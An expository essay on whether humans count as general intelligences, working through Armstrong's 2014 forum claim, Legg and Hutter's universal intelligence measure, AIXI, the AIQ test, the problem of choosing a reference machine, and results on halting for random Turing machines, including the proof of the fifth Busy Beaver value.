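# Whether humans are general intelligences, and whether it is worth testing

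## The question and the terms it uses

In the loosest sense, a general intelligence is a mind that copes well with many different kinds of problems. Humans are the usual example. But psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers mean different things by "general", and humans may not qualify under some of those meanings. People can learn organic chemistry and Portuguese, but they are slow and error-prone at many tasks that a short computer program finishes instantly, and there is no obvious rule for deciding which tasks should count.

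In August 2014 a short exchange put this doubt in a testable form. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He wrote mostly about the possibility that a machine good at everything is much harder to build than his readers assumed, but in one paragraph he said that humans are very far from being general intelligences. People solve a lot of problems presented in formats that suit human learning, he wrote, but they would be "pretty hopeless" at predicting what a random complicated Turing machine does. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that follows a finite table of rules to read, write and move along a tape. Armstrong also expected humans to score very low on the scale of intelligence behind AIXI, a theoretical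 agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed to do as well as possible across all computable environments.

A commenter took the scale in question to be "Legg's AIQ", the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a practical estimate that Shane Legg and Joel Veness make by sampling random programs. The blog Bayesian Investor, in notes on a talk that Legg gave in 2010, had already imagined tracking AI systems on such a test to see when the trend would cross the human level. The commenter found both low and reasonable human scores plausible, and thought reasonable ones more likely if the person had a computer. The commenter also thought the result would probably depend a good deal on how long the person had to think. One could run the experiment, the commenter said, but it might be a poor use of resources, and the commenter asked what decision would depend on whether humans were general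 intelligences.

Armstrong replied that the answer mattered because it could expose some metaphors that might have no justification. He added that if humans turned out to be generally intelligent, especially without computers, it would surprise him and be strong evidence for a "single-ish scale of intelligence". He had no data to support his expectation that they are not. Elsewhere in the thread he wrote that, as far as he could tell, every measure of intelligence not modelled on humans ranks them as not particularly high, but he cited no scores.

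Another participant, evidently Wei Dai, a regular on the forum, objected to testing general intelligence by the ability to predict the behaviour of random Turing machines, because nothing with limited computing power can do it. If that is right, we learn very little about humans from their failure, since any other system with limited computing power would fail too. Wei Dai thought evolution had produced about as satisfactory a general intelligence as we could reasonably expect, and pointed to the hundreds of trades, including chemical engineering and programming, that people have taken up without first evolving specialists for each.

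### Turing machines, universal machines and program length

A Turing machine is easier to grasp by running one than by reading a definition. The tape is a row of cells, endless in both directions, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1. A head stands over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states, and the rule for each step depends on two things only: the current state and the symbol under the head. Here is a complete machine with two states, A and B:

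A0:1RB, A1:1LB, B0:1LA, B1:1RH

Under the first rule, if the machine is in state A and its head is on a 0, it writes 1, moves right and goes into state B. The other three rules work the same way, with L for left and H for halt. The machine starts in state A on a blank tape, which is all 0s. Four neighbouring cells are numbered from left to right, and the head begins on cell 3.

| Step | Rule in force | Cells 1 to 4 afterwards | Head moves to | Next state |
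|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A0 | 0 0 1 0 | cell 4 | B |
| 2 | B0 | 0 0 1 1 | cell 3 | A |
| 3 | A1 | 0 0 1 1 | cell 2 | B |
| 4 | B0 | 0 1 1 1 | cell 1 | A |
| 5 | A0 | 1 1 1 1 | cell 2 | B |
| 6 | B1 | 1 1 1 1 | cell 3 | halt |

The machine halts after six steps and leaves four 1s. If one letter is changed so that B0 moves right instead of left, the head keeps moving right forever, writing 1s. A reader can quickly see why this happens with two states, but usually can't with fifty.

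Predicting a Turing machine means answering questions about it, such as whether it halts or what is on its tape after a thousand steps, with less work than running it would take. Armstrong didn't specify which question he meant or how much work the predictor could do first, and the commenter's point about thinking time concerns this omission. Given an afternoon and a pencil, a person could work out step 500 of a small machine by performing all 500 steps, but that wouldn't be prediction in this sense.

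A universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a machine with one fixed table of rules can do this. If its tape holds another machine's table, written as a string of symbols, along with that machine's input, the universal machine computes whatever the other machine would have computed. A system with this power is Turing-complete. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, apart from the memory limits of real computers.

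The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine, produce it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program, something like "repeat 01 half a million times". A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The choice of reference machine changes these lengths, but for any two machines the lengths differ by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the object.

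This gives "simple" and "complicated" exact meanings and separates two predictions in Armstrong's paragraph. The first is about random complicated machines, which have no short description. The second is about scores on the scale behind AIXI, which gives simple environments much more weight than complicated ones. A person could be useless on every complicated machine and still get a decent score from the simple ones, so Armstrong's first prediction could be right even if his second is wrong.

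### Five meanings of "general intelligence"

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. The g factor is the statistical factor that summarises those correlations, and "general" here means roughly "common to the tests". Armstrong called the name a misnomer, since correlation among human abilities doesn't show that humans are able across all domains. The wiki entry *general intelligence* makes the same distinction with an analogy from flight. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane wants to know how birds stay up at all, and a factor that explains why some pigeons fly better than others would not help much. The g factor also describes a population, so it could not be calculated from the scores of a last surviving human, even though she could still reason.

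A quite different meaning of "general" is good performance over all computable environments. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected well-known informal definitions of human intelligence from experts, extracted their essential features and turned them into a mathematical measure for arbitrary machines. The measure is an agent's expected reward over every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more. No agent can get a perfect score. Suppose someone puts a long random string through a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, and publishes only the output. A trivial program with the original string stored inside it can identify the string, but a superintelligence without access to that program can't. This example, from the same wiki entry, shows that generality in this sense has to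 be a matter of degree.

One can also ask whether an agent could, in principle, compute anything computable. People could, because anyone who can follow the two-state table above can follow any table, given enough paper and patience. A cheap phone could too, so this kind of generality does not distinguish humans from their machines. In *Are people smarter than machines?*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire describe physical machines as devices that humans design to simulate human rule-following. They think the question of whether a machine could emulate human abilities has no well-defined answer, and they would rather drop "general intelligence" and ask how useful machines are at particular tasks.

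*General intelligence* uses the phrase in another sense, to mean the ability to learn many domains that nothing in one's design anticipated. A bee hatches able to build hives and a beaver has an instinct for dams, while a human can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb inside it. The relevant comparison is with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours and who have not discovered special relativity. The ability need not be perfectly general. People find walking much easier to learn than calculus, although calculus is objectively the easier problem. The entry also warns against inferring, from the fact that no mind can solve everything, that there is nothing remarkable about how much humans can learn. I think the warning is fair, and it applies to anyone who would use the random Turing machine to dismiss human generality altogether. The chimpanzee comparison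 shows that something sets humans apart, but not that it is a single capacity.

Finally, "general" can mean matching the range of tasks that humans do, which is probably now the most common meaning in discussions of AI. AI Impacts, a research group, defines human-level AI as AI that can reproduce, approximately, everything a human can do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper of February 2026, quotes a similar standard from 2014, which requires enough general intelligence to "substitute for humans across the board". This standard makes humans general by definition, so no experiment could show that they aren't. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) objected to defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, because a big enough look-up table (a stored list of answers with no thinking behind it)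 could in principle meet that definition.

A mind could have either learning or human range without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because we know of only one species that has both. *General intelligence* raises the possibility of a mind that is weaker than a human's overall and lacks our evolved knack for throwing stones or outwitting rivals, but could still learn a far wider range of subjects than a chimpanzee can.

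### How the meanings come apart in one person

A psychologist would give a low g score to a bus driver who does worse than average on most mental tests. With a pencil, she can still follow the two-state table and arrive at four 1s, so in principle she can compute anything. But she would struggle to work out what a random fifty-state table leaves on the tape after a billion steps. At one step a second, without sleep, the run would take her nearly 32 years, and there may be no shortcut. As a learner, she is about as general as anything known. She reads, drives a twelve-tonne vehicle through traffic and gets by in a second language, although evolution did not prepare her ancestors for any of these in particular.

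She doesn't match the human range, because she can't do surgery or prove theorems in topology. Most people can't do those things either, and nobody can do everything that some human can. The standard fits the species much better than it fits any individual, which matters because the test's subjects would be individuals.

Armstrong seems to have used the phrase in more than one way. *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence*, apparently an earlier post of his, opens by calling humans the only example of general intelligence "we're sure of". (The attribution is a guess from the post's subject. It raises the suspicion that a narrow AI tuned to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, could pass it. *The flawed Turing test* develops a very similar idea, and a commenter there calls its author "Stuart".) The post adds that people with mild autism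 remain fully general intelligences, but that their general intelligence is not enough to make up for their impaired social skills. This is the learning sense of the phrase, or close to it. The 2014 statement that humans are "very far from being general intelligences" is about all computable environments, so it is compatible with the earlier one.

He also moved back quickly. In *Another type of intelligence explosion* (21 August 2014), he said he agreed with Wei Dai that some level of general intelligence, "such as that humans seem to possess", looked like a great advantage, though perhaps one with diminishing returns.

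*General intelligence test*, from May 2013 and apparently also by Armstrong, takes an intermediate position. It defines a general intelligence as one that doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment. By this definition, generality comes in degrees, since individual humans are stupid in many domains but groups of humans with computers and enough time are much less so. Whether to call humans general is then "a matter of taste and emphasis". One commenter asked what a definition achieves if nothing satisfies it. Another pointed out that people fail even without exotic environments, for example at finding a typo in an HTML file. At the other extreme, one answer in the forum discussion *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* is that nearly all humans do. It claims that human minds contain the algorithm for general intelligence, which is limited only by the brain's computing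 power and lack of access to its own instincts. This answer treats generality as something one either has or lacks, and assumes that there is a single algorithm for it.

I don't think the question is only a matter of "taste and emphasis". Taste may decide which meaning of "general intelligence" a speaker picks, but once they have picked one, there is an answer to whether humans meet it. If the meaning is performance over all computable environments, the answer would be a number.

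## Scoring an agent over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter get that number by treating every task as a game played in turns. On each turn, the agent (whatever they want to score) picks one action from a fixed list, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent can use everything that has happened so far to choose its next action. It isn't told the rules, so it has to learn from the rewards it receives how to earn more.

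Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. Each turn, the player guesses whether a toss of both coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to always guess 1. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this format with a little imagination. They put no conditions on what goes on inside the agent, and one of their examples is "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard".

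### From one game to one score

An agent's value in an environment, written V, is its expected total reward over the whole game. Researchers usually keep this total finite by discounting rewards more the later they come. Legg and Hutter rejected this because the discount factor also determines how far ahead an agent benefits from planning. A factor of 0.95 per turn gives a horizon of about 20 turns, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. They instead required the total reward in every environment to be at most 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

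Legg and Hutter then had to combine the values from different environments. They include every environment whose behaviour a program can compute, and random ones count if the program can compute their probabilities. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which they justify by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues with 58. Someone who answers 58 loses the mark, even though the answer is mathematically valid.

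An environment whose Kolmogorov complexity is K bits has weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ runs over all the computable environments that respect the limit on rewards.

Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks some example agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly, because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. An agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation does better. An agent that also remembers the previous turn does better still, since it can learn to alternate between two actions when that earns more reward. An agent that plans two turns ahead can handle a playground slide, where climbing earns nothing now but sliding down earns more than resting at the bottom. Deep Blue, the IBM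 computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, ranks below the simple table-keeping agent because it can only play chess.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI is the agent that maximises this sum. Before each action, it weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits the agent's history so far. It then works out the possible futures under each environment and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

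Nobody can build AIXI because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which is not computable. Finding that program would require ruling out all the shorter ones, some of which run forever, and no general method can tell a program that will never stop from one that just hasn't stopped yet. Even if someone supplied all the complexities, calculating the expectations would be infeasible in practice. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure is not computable either, since its formula includes Kolmogorov complexity. They offer it as a definition, which a practical test can only approximate.

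### Three environments and two agents

A toy example with three environments shows how the weights work. The environments, Lever, Coins and Slide, have complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, though real complexities would be larger. A specialist has mastered Lever and is poor at the other two, while a generalist is fairly good at all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Specialist's points | Generalist's value | Generalist's points |
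|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| Coins | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.7 | 0.088 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.7 | 0.022 |
| Total | | | | 0.281 | | 0.284 |

The specialist does badly in two of the three environments, but it scores almost the same as the other agent because it happens to be perfect in the one with most of the weight.

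These complexities hold for only one reference machine. Suppose that on a different machine Lever takes 5 bits and Slide takes 2. The specialist's perfect play in Lever now earns 0.031 points, and its 0.2 in Slide earns 0.05. Although neither agent has changed, the specialist's total falls by more than 60%, to 0.106, while the generalist's stays at 0.284.

### Why failing on complicated machines costs so little

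Even if Armstrong is right that people are hopeless at random complicated machines, it doesn't follow that they would score low on universal intelligence. An environment of 30 bits has a weight of 2^(−30), so a person who earned nothing there would lose less than a billionth of a point compared with one who played it perfectly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, treats this as a fault of the measure. It points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the environments at or below 100.

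The figure of 100 bits is too simple, though. A single 101-bit environment has almost no weight, but there are enormous numbers of them and their weights add up. All the weights sum to at most 1, so environments beyond some level of complexity must have negligible total weight, but that level may be well above 100 bits and depends on the reference machine. Someone who failed in every environment that requires more than a very short program could lose a noticeable part of the score.

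An agent can also do well in an environment it cannot predict. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with a rich and complicated structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every agent would get a perfect score even though none could predict the next observation. Other environments are simple by the definition but nearly impossible for a person to do well in, such as a short program that generates random-looking digits and rewards only correct guesses of the next one. A human score would therefore depend on how many of the short programs people can work out.

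Legg and Hutter made no firm prediction about how humans would score. They expected a human to find and exploit the structure of extremely simple environments. For more complex ones they thought it hard to say, because much of the brain is set up to process input from the human senses. They wondered whether people might do no better than some machine learning algorithms, and said this was difficult to know without experiments. Armstrong's prediction of a very low human score is compatible with these views, but he needs a separate argument for it.

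### AIQ: sampling programs instead of summing over them

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test that an ordinary computer can run. They avoided the uncomputable weights by sampling programs whose bits are each chosen by a coin toss. A particular program of n bits then comes up with probability 2^(−n), so shorter programs come up more often, in roughly the proportions the definition requires. The tester runs the agent against a large sample of these programs and takes the unweighted average of its rewards.

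This saves a great deal of computing. For the C-test, an earlier test made of letter sequences, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs, a search that AIQ doesn't need. But the tester knows only the length of one program that produces an environment, not how complex the environment really is, because a long program can do something simple.

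Legg and Veness chose BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller, as the reference machine. Its eight commands move a pointer left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number under the pointer, read a symbol, write a symbol, and open or close a loop. Any string of these commands is a valid program as long as the loops match up. Legg and Veness added a command that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. On each turn, the machine receives the agent's current and earlier actions and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the observation.

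The three-symbol program ",.." is an example of an environment. It reads the agent's action and outputs it first as the reward, then as the observation. If the actions are the numbers 0 to 4, choosing 4 earns +100 every time, and a learner should discover this within a few turns.

Many random programs are useless as tests. Some never finish, so Legg and Veness set a limit of 1,000 computation steps per turn and threw out any program that exceeded it. They also ended the turn when a program tried to write more symbols than allowed, after which about 90% of programs finished in time. They deleted commands that cancel each other, such as a step right followed by a step left, and kept only programs that both read and wrote.

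The first bit of every program determines whether all its rewards change sign. The program ",.." therefore gives a reward of −100 for action 4 and +100 for action 0 in half of the cases, and the reverse in the other half. An agent that always chooses 4 averages zero. So does any other agent that ignores its rewards, including one that acts at random, so an agent has to learn from its rewards to average above zero.

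Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent on a machine with five symbols. Except for the slowest agent, MC-AIXI, which Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) developed, they used 10,000 sampled programs per test. With 100,000 turns per program, the agents finished in the order that the theory would suggest:

| Order, from the lowest AIQ | Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Picks actions at random |
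| 2 | Freq | Picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations |
| 3 | Q(0) | Q-learning: estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation |
| 4 | Q(λ) | Q-learning that also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions |
| 5 | HLQ(λ) | The same, but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 6 | MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by building a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

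Legg and Veness give an exact score only for Random, which got the expected zero, and plot the others on a graph. All the learning agents scored lower when they had fewer turns to learn in. The ranking stayed the same, except that MC-AIXI, which learns its more elaborate model slowly, lost its advantage. MC-AIXI's AIQ rose consistently when it could simulate more futures before each action. Using more of its history helped only up to a depth of about 8, although the error bars were too wide to be sure the gains stopped there.

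Legg and Veness also looked at which programs the sampling produced. Almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but programs of 20 symbols or more still made up a significant share. At three bits or a little more per symbol, 20 symbols come to at least 60 bits. So AIQ's environments aren't all trivial patterns, even though every additional bit halves the chance of a given program. Programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting as environments. By about 30 symbols, many seemed "quite incomprehensible" to Legg and Veness, even though they had designed the test. That fits Armstrong's expectation about complicated machines, but they formed this impression by reading code, not by trying to earn rewards.

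### Later tests, and the missing human score

Ondřej Vadinský, who has done most of the later work on AIQ, repeated the original experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). His results agreed well with the published ones for Freq and the three versions of Q-learning, but his values for MC-AIXI differed. Legg and Veness had reported that changing the number of available symbols made no qualitative difference. Vadinský found that this held for observations, but the number of actions seemed to matter somewhat. He judged the test reliable overall, though it depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. It also shows only small differences among agents, which suggested to him that the test may not yet be complex enough. The same year, he published a method for improving the environments through semantic analysis, which examines what a program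 does as well as how it is written.

The agents in the original test were simple even for 2011. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compares two agents that use neural networks, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation, with classical Q-learning. The two newer methods started from a lower AIQ and the three agents differed a lot with little training, but all reached a similar maximum with enough of it. Q-learning dates from 1989, so this result may mean that the environments don't reward what the newer methods are good at, as one would expect if Vadinský is right about complexity. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvořák, 2025) extends the work to a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

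All of these agents are programs. There seems to be no published AIQ score for a human, so AIQ does not support Armstrong's remark that measures not modelled on humans do not rank them particularly high. The closest result Legg and Veness mention is from a related test with much smaller environments, in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. Time is one obstacle to testing people, since a person taking one action per second would need almost 28 hours for 100,000 turns in a single environment program, and the artificial agents went through thousands of them.

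### Choosing the reference machine to get the answer one wants

Swapping the complexities of Lever and Slide changed each by only 3 bits. A few bits hardly matter in the Kolmogorov complexity of a million-digit string, but in the intelligence score, complexity is in an exponent. Three bits multiply or divide an environment's weight by 8, and 20 bits by about a million. So even with a fixed limit on how much program lengths can differ between two machines, the choice of machine can greatly affect which agents score as intelligent.

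Legg and Veness credit Bill Hibbard with raising this problem in 2009, in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, and call it perhaps the most worrying problem for the universal intelligence measure. Leike and Hutter (2015) then proved how severe it can be, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Hutter, who had invented AIXI, was criticizing a measure he had helped define.

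In one of their proofs, they define an environment that gives no reward forever if an agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward forever if it is any other. This environment is computable, so the sum already includes it. They then choose a reference machine on which the environment's program is so short that it carries 99.9% of the weight. If AIXI still uses the old machine for its own calculations, it scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The same method would work against a person whose first action the designer knew in advance.

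It is just as easy to choose a machine that gives an agent a high score. Leike and Hutter take any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, and build an environment that acts normally while the agent sticks to it but permanently stops giving reward after the first deviation. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, deviating is almost never worth the risk, and the chosen behaviour scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective, and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to a choice of machine.

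Banning contrived machines would require a definition of "natural", and nobody has found one that works, though Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Markus Müller tried rating each machine by how easily the others can simulate it, but no stable set of ratings exists. Another option is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs. This only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine, and it may not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine rigged to make an agent follow a favoured behaviour unless it expects less than a thousandth of the possible reward needs at most 10 extra bits to simulate the standard one. Simulating the rigged machine on the standard one takes a program whose length depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the standard machine and the favoured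 behaviour, and this program can also be fairly short if the behaviour is as simple as "do nothing".

Legg and Veness had replied to Hibbard with evidence instead of a definition. They accepted that bad reference machines exist, but expected a simple and fairly natural one to give sensible results. BF did, and because it was the first and only machine they tried, they had some hope that it was not special. The results also stayed qualitatively the same when they changed the number of symbols, the order of reward and observation, or the computation limit. They acknowledged that BF was a single data point and that other machines would need to be tested.

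The reply is a reasonable defence of AIQ as a tool for comparing learning algorithms. Legg and Veness also run every program both with its normal rewards and with them reversed, so "do nothing" scores zero on any reference machine, which rules out the most embarrassing of the later results. But a reference machine can still favour one learner's assumptions over another's. The results were "sensible" in that the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. There is no agreed expectation of where a human should rank between Freq and MC-AIXI, so a surprising human score could reflect the person or the machine, and the test alone couldn't show which.

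Legg and Veness describe how other reference machines would favour different environments. One that resembled the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. A more complex machine might have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that short programs could describe worlds with solid objects. Legg and Veness preferred a simple machine for their first tests, partly because a realistic one is far harder to develop. People would probably do much better on the machine with space and physics than on BF, since they have spent their lives among solid objects. Armstrong's prediction about human scores could therefore be right for one machine and wrong for the other.

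## How far the behaviour of random Turing machines can be predicted

Armstrong's other prediction is that people would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a random complicated Turing machine. It involves no rewards or weights, and it could refer to either of two tasks, which are hard for different reasons.

The predictor might be given the machine's rule table and have to work out what the machine will do. Anyone can run the table by hand, so this test measures speed and the ability to find shortcuts, such as noticing that the head can only move right.

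Alternatively, the predictor might see only the machine's output, say 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, and have to guess the next symbol. Patience alone is not enough, because the predictor has to think of a rule. In this example, the rule is to take the sequence so far and append a copy with the 0s and 1s swapped, so 0 grows to 01, then 0110, then 01101001, and the next symbol is 1. The agents in the AIQ test are in this position.

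### The halting problem

The best-studied question about a rule table is whether the machine ever halts, the same question that makes Kolmogorov complexity uncomputable. Turing proved that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Suppose such a program existed. It could be used to build a second program that reads the text of any program, checks whether that program would halt when given its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When the second program is given its own text, it halts exactly when the first program answers that it won't, so the first program is wrong in this case.

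This rules out a method that is right about all machines, but not one that is right about nearly all of them. A machine picked at random probably looks nothing like the contrary program.

### What most random machines do

In 2006, Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that a very simple method can decide whether almost every Turing machine of one common type halts. The tape has a left end, where the head starts. If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off and the computation ends without officially halting. A random machine with n states has randomly chosen rules for what to write, which way to move, and which of the n states, or the halt state, comes next.

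We can test whether a machine with n states halts by running it for at most n steps. If it halts or falls off the tape before it repeats a state, the question is settled. The share of n-state machines for which this works approaches 100% as n grows.

The proof treats the head's movement as a random walk for as long as the machine keeps entering new states. Each of those steps uses a rule the machine hasn't used before, and across all possible machines, half of these rules move the head left and half move it right. George Pólya showed in 1921 that such a walk eventually reaches the left edge with probability 1. A machine with enough states will usually keep entering new ones until then. Half of all random machines fall off the edge at the first step, and another eighth fall off at the third.

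Convergence to this limit is slow, however. By the same calculation, about a quarter of machines with fifty states return to an old state first, and this share stays above 1% until machines have tens of millions of states.

Almost none of the large machines halt, because nearly all of them fall off the tape. Someone who answered "it doesn't halt" every time, without looking at the table, would almost always be right. Machines with long random tables typically behave simply on this tape, even though the tables themselves are complicated as text.

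Much of this depends on the tape having an end. On a tape endless in both directions, like the one in the two-state example, the head can't fall off and the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov could then decide whether a machine halts only if it has no rule leading to the halt state. Each of the 2n rules avoids that state with probability n/(n+1), so the chance that all of them do approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows. They left open whether any method can decide halting for a majority of machines on the two-way tape. They also warned that "almost all" can depend on details that people normally ignore. For example, almost every C++ program would be trivial if every text with a syntax error counted as a program that does nothing.

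*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set like this almost decidable, meaning that a program can settle membership everywhere except on a part whose share shrinks to zero. The practical difficulty for a test of human prediction is that a random sample might contain almost none of the hard cases, which are all in that part.

### Programs that stop early or never

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay asked how likely a random N-bit program on a universal machine is to stop later if it hasn't stopped by some time T. Infinitely many running times can't all be equally likely, so they assumed a computable probability distribution over them. They could then calculate a T after which the probability of a later stop is as small as one likes. This follows fairly directly from the assumption, since any such distribution makes very long times rare.

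They also gave an argument that relies less on the assumption. If an N-bit program halts after t steps, then "run this program and count the steps" describes t, and that description is only slightly longer than the program. Most large numbers have no description that short. So once an N-bit program has run for somewhat more than 2^(2N) steps, the later times at which it could still halt are very sparse.

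This supports betting that a program that has run for a very long time will never stop, a rule of thumb that a person could use as easily as a computer. But the run time required before making that bet is far too long to reach in practice. For a 100-bit program, it is more than 10^60 steps. Calude and Stay cite a 3,484-bit program that halts only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture, and they call it hopeless to run such programs for long enough. The required run time also depends on the universal machine, and a designer could make it tiny for a chosen program by building that program into the machine.

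### Every machine with five states

People have recently replaced such bets with proofs for one size of machine. In 1962, the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game, which asks for the largest number of steps, written S(n), that a machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank two-way tape before it halts. Machines that never halt don't count. S(2) is 6, so the two-state machine that halted after six steps is a champion.

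Anyone who knows S(n) can tell whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will. No program can compute S(n) for every n, since that would solve the halting problem, but people can try to find individual values. S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless" in 1963, but Allen Brady published a proof of its value in 1983. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The following year, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

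*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof, which came out of an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Hundreds of people took part in the discussions, and most contributors had no academic post. In 2024, an anonymous contributor called mxdys completed a version in Coq, software that checks every logical step of a proof.

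There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables, but the proof had to deal with only 181,385,789 machines. It starts with an empty table and runs it. Whenever a machine reaches a rule that is still blank, the proof branches into every way of filling it in, so it never fills in rules that a machine can't reach. It also skips most machines that differ only in the names of their states or are mirror images of each other.

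| How the proof settled the machine | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It halted in a short run, or a program detected a loop | 175,373,810 | 96.7% |
| A program found a closed set using short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 | 3.3% |
| Three more elaborate kinds of closed set | 6,617 | 0.004% |
| It halted in a run of up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0.0001% |
| It reduced to a machine already settled | 24 | under 0.0001% |
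| People wrote an individual proof | 13 | under 0.0001% |

The loop detector records the machine's state and the symbol under its head at each step, and looks for a sequence that occurs twice in a row. If both occurrences start with the head in the same place, the machine is repeating itself exactly. If both start with the head at the furthest point it has reached so far in one direction, the machine is repeating the same pattern further along the tape. Either way, it will never halt. About 127 million machines looped, and more than 48 million halted early.

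Closed-set methods can prove, without finding a loop, that a machine never halts. They use a set of situations that includes the starting position, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. For example, for the altered two-state machine, in which B0 moves right instead of left, take all the situations in which the cell under the head and every cell to its right hold 0. The blank tape is one of these. From any of them, the machine writes a 1 and moves right onto another 0, so it stays in the set. It can only halt by reading a 1 in state B, which never happens inside the set. For most of the remaining machines, a program can find a suitable set.

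For 13 machines, the automated methods in the proof failed. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 10^51 steps and then settles into a loop that takes about 8.5 billion steps to repeat. Skelet #10 keeps two counters that write numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two), and it would halt if the counters ever got out of sync. Skelet #17 updates a growing list of numbers by a complicated set of rules. In *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, Xu (2024) proved by hand that it never halts, after every earlier attempt to classify it had failed. mxdys's separate proof in Coq is almost 7,000 lines long.

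The machines are named after Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, whose program had left 43 machines unsolved in 2003. All 13 were among those 43 or among others he said were easy to prove by hand. Five of the 13 are similar to one another, and a later automated method reportedly handles these too.

Trivial machines are even more common among five-state tables drawn at random than in the enumeration. In 4 out of 21 tables, the first rule sends the head in one direction forever. The enumeration counts those 3.2 trillion tables as only two machines.

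### Six states and beyond

The enumeration for six states contains about 33 billion machines. Blanchard and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 1,214 of them, roughly one in 27 million, were still unsolved after automated methods and some 2,000 individual proofs. They predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they present this as continuing a tradition of failed predictions about the busy beaver game.

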